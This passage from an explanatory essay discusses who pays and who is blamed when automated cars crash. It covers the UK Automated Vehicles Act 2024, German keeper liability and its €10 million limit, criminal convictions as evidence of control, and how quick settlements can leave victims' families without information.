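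The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with blame separately from payment. Once it is fully in force, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised car will generally not be guilty of an offence because of how the car drives itself. She will still have to take over when the car properly signals her to, and will remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The regulator will be able to fine the company responsible for the car's driving. This comes close to what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted, since the state won't accuse a user of bad driving she had no duty to prevent.

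In Germany, a car's keeper is whoever has the use of it and pays its running costs, which for a driverless taxi would normally be the company. Keepers have long been liable for damage their cars cause, no matter who was driving or how carefully, except in events such as natural disasters. German lawmakers kept this rule for automated cars but doubled the limit on what a keeper owes for deaths and injuries in one crash, from €5 million to €10 million. Someone who turns on a system that may prompt her to take over still counts as the driver. She has to stay alert enough to respond, and she is liable along with the keeper unless she can show she wasn't at fault.

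### Paying for a crash and controlling the car

In Germany, if a car's keeper lends it to her sister, who drives it into a shop window, the keeper must pay for the damage even if she was asleep at home and controlled nothing about the drive except whether to lend the car. The law holds her liable because she keeps a dangerous machine for her own benefit, and because the shopkeeper needs to know whom to ask for payment. Her liability therefore shows only who must pay, not who controlled the car.

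A criminal conviction for negligence implies something stronger, that the person could and should have acted differently. It is therefore some evidence that she had control, though no better than the evidence the court heard. A guilty plea may be weaker evidence, since people sometimes plead guilty to a lesser charge to avoid risking a long sentence. The absence of a conviction is equally weak evidence that someone lacked control. Nobody at Uber went to prison, yet the company had decided which safety systems would work in all its test cars.

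Liability can also give people a reason to use the control they have. If a taxi company has to pay for every cyclist its cars injure, it saves money by having them leave cyclists more room, and its insurer may insist on it. Charging passengers instead would only encourage them to ride less. It makes sense to charge the company even for crashes that none of its employees could have prevented, because doing so can make future crashes less likely.

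If a driverless taxi kills a cyclist and the company settles quickly, the cyclist's family will know who owed them money, but the company may never have to tell them what the car detected, what the engineers knew about its faults or who decided to keep it on the road. The family would need that information to learn whether anyone could have prevented the death.
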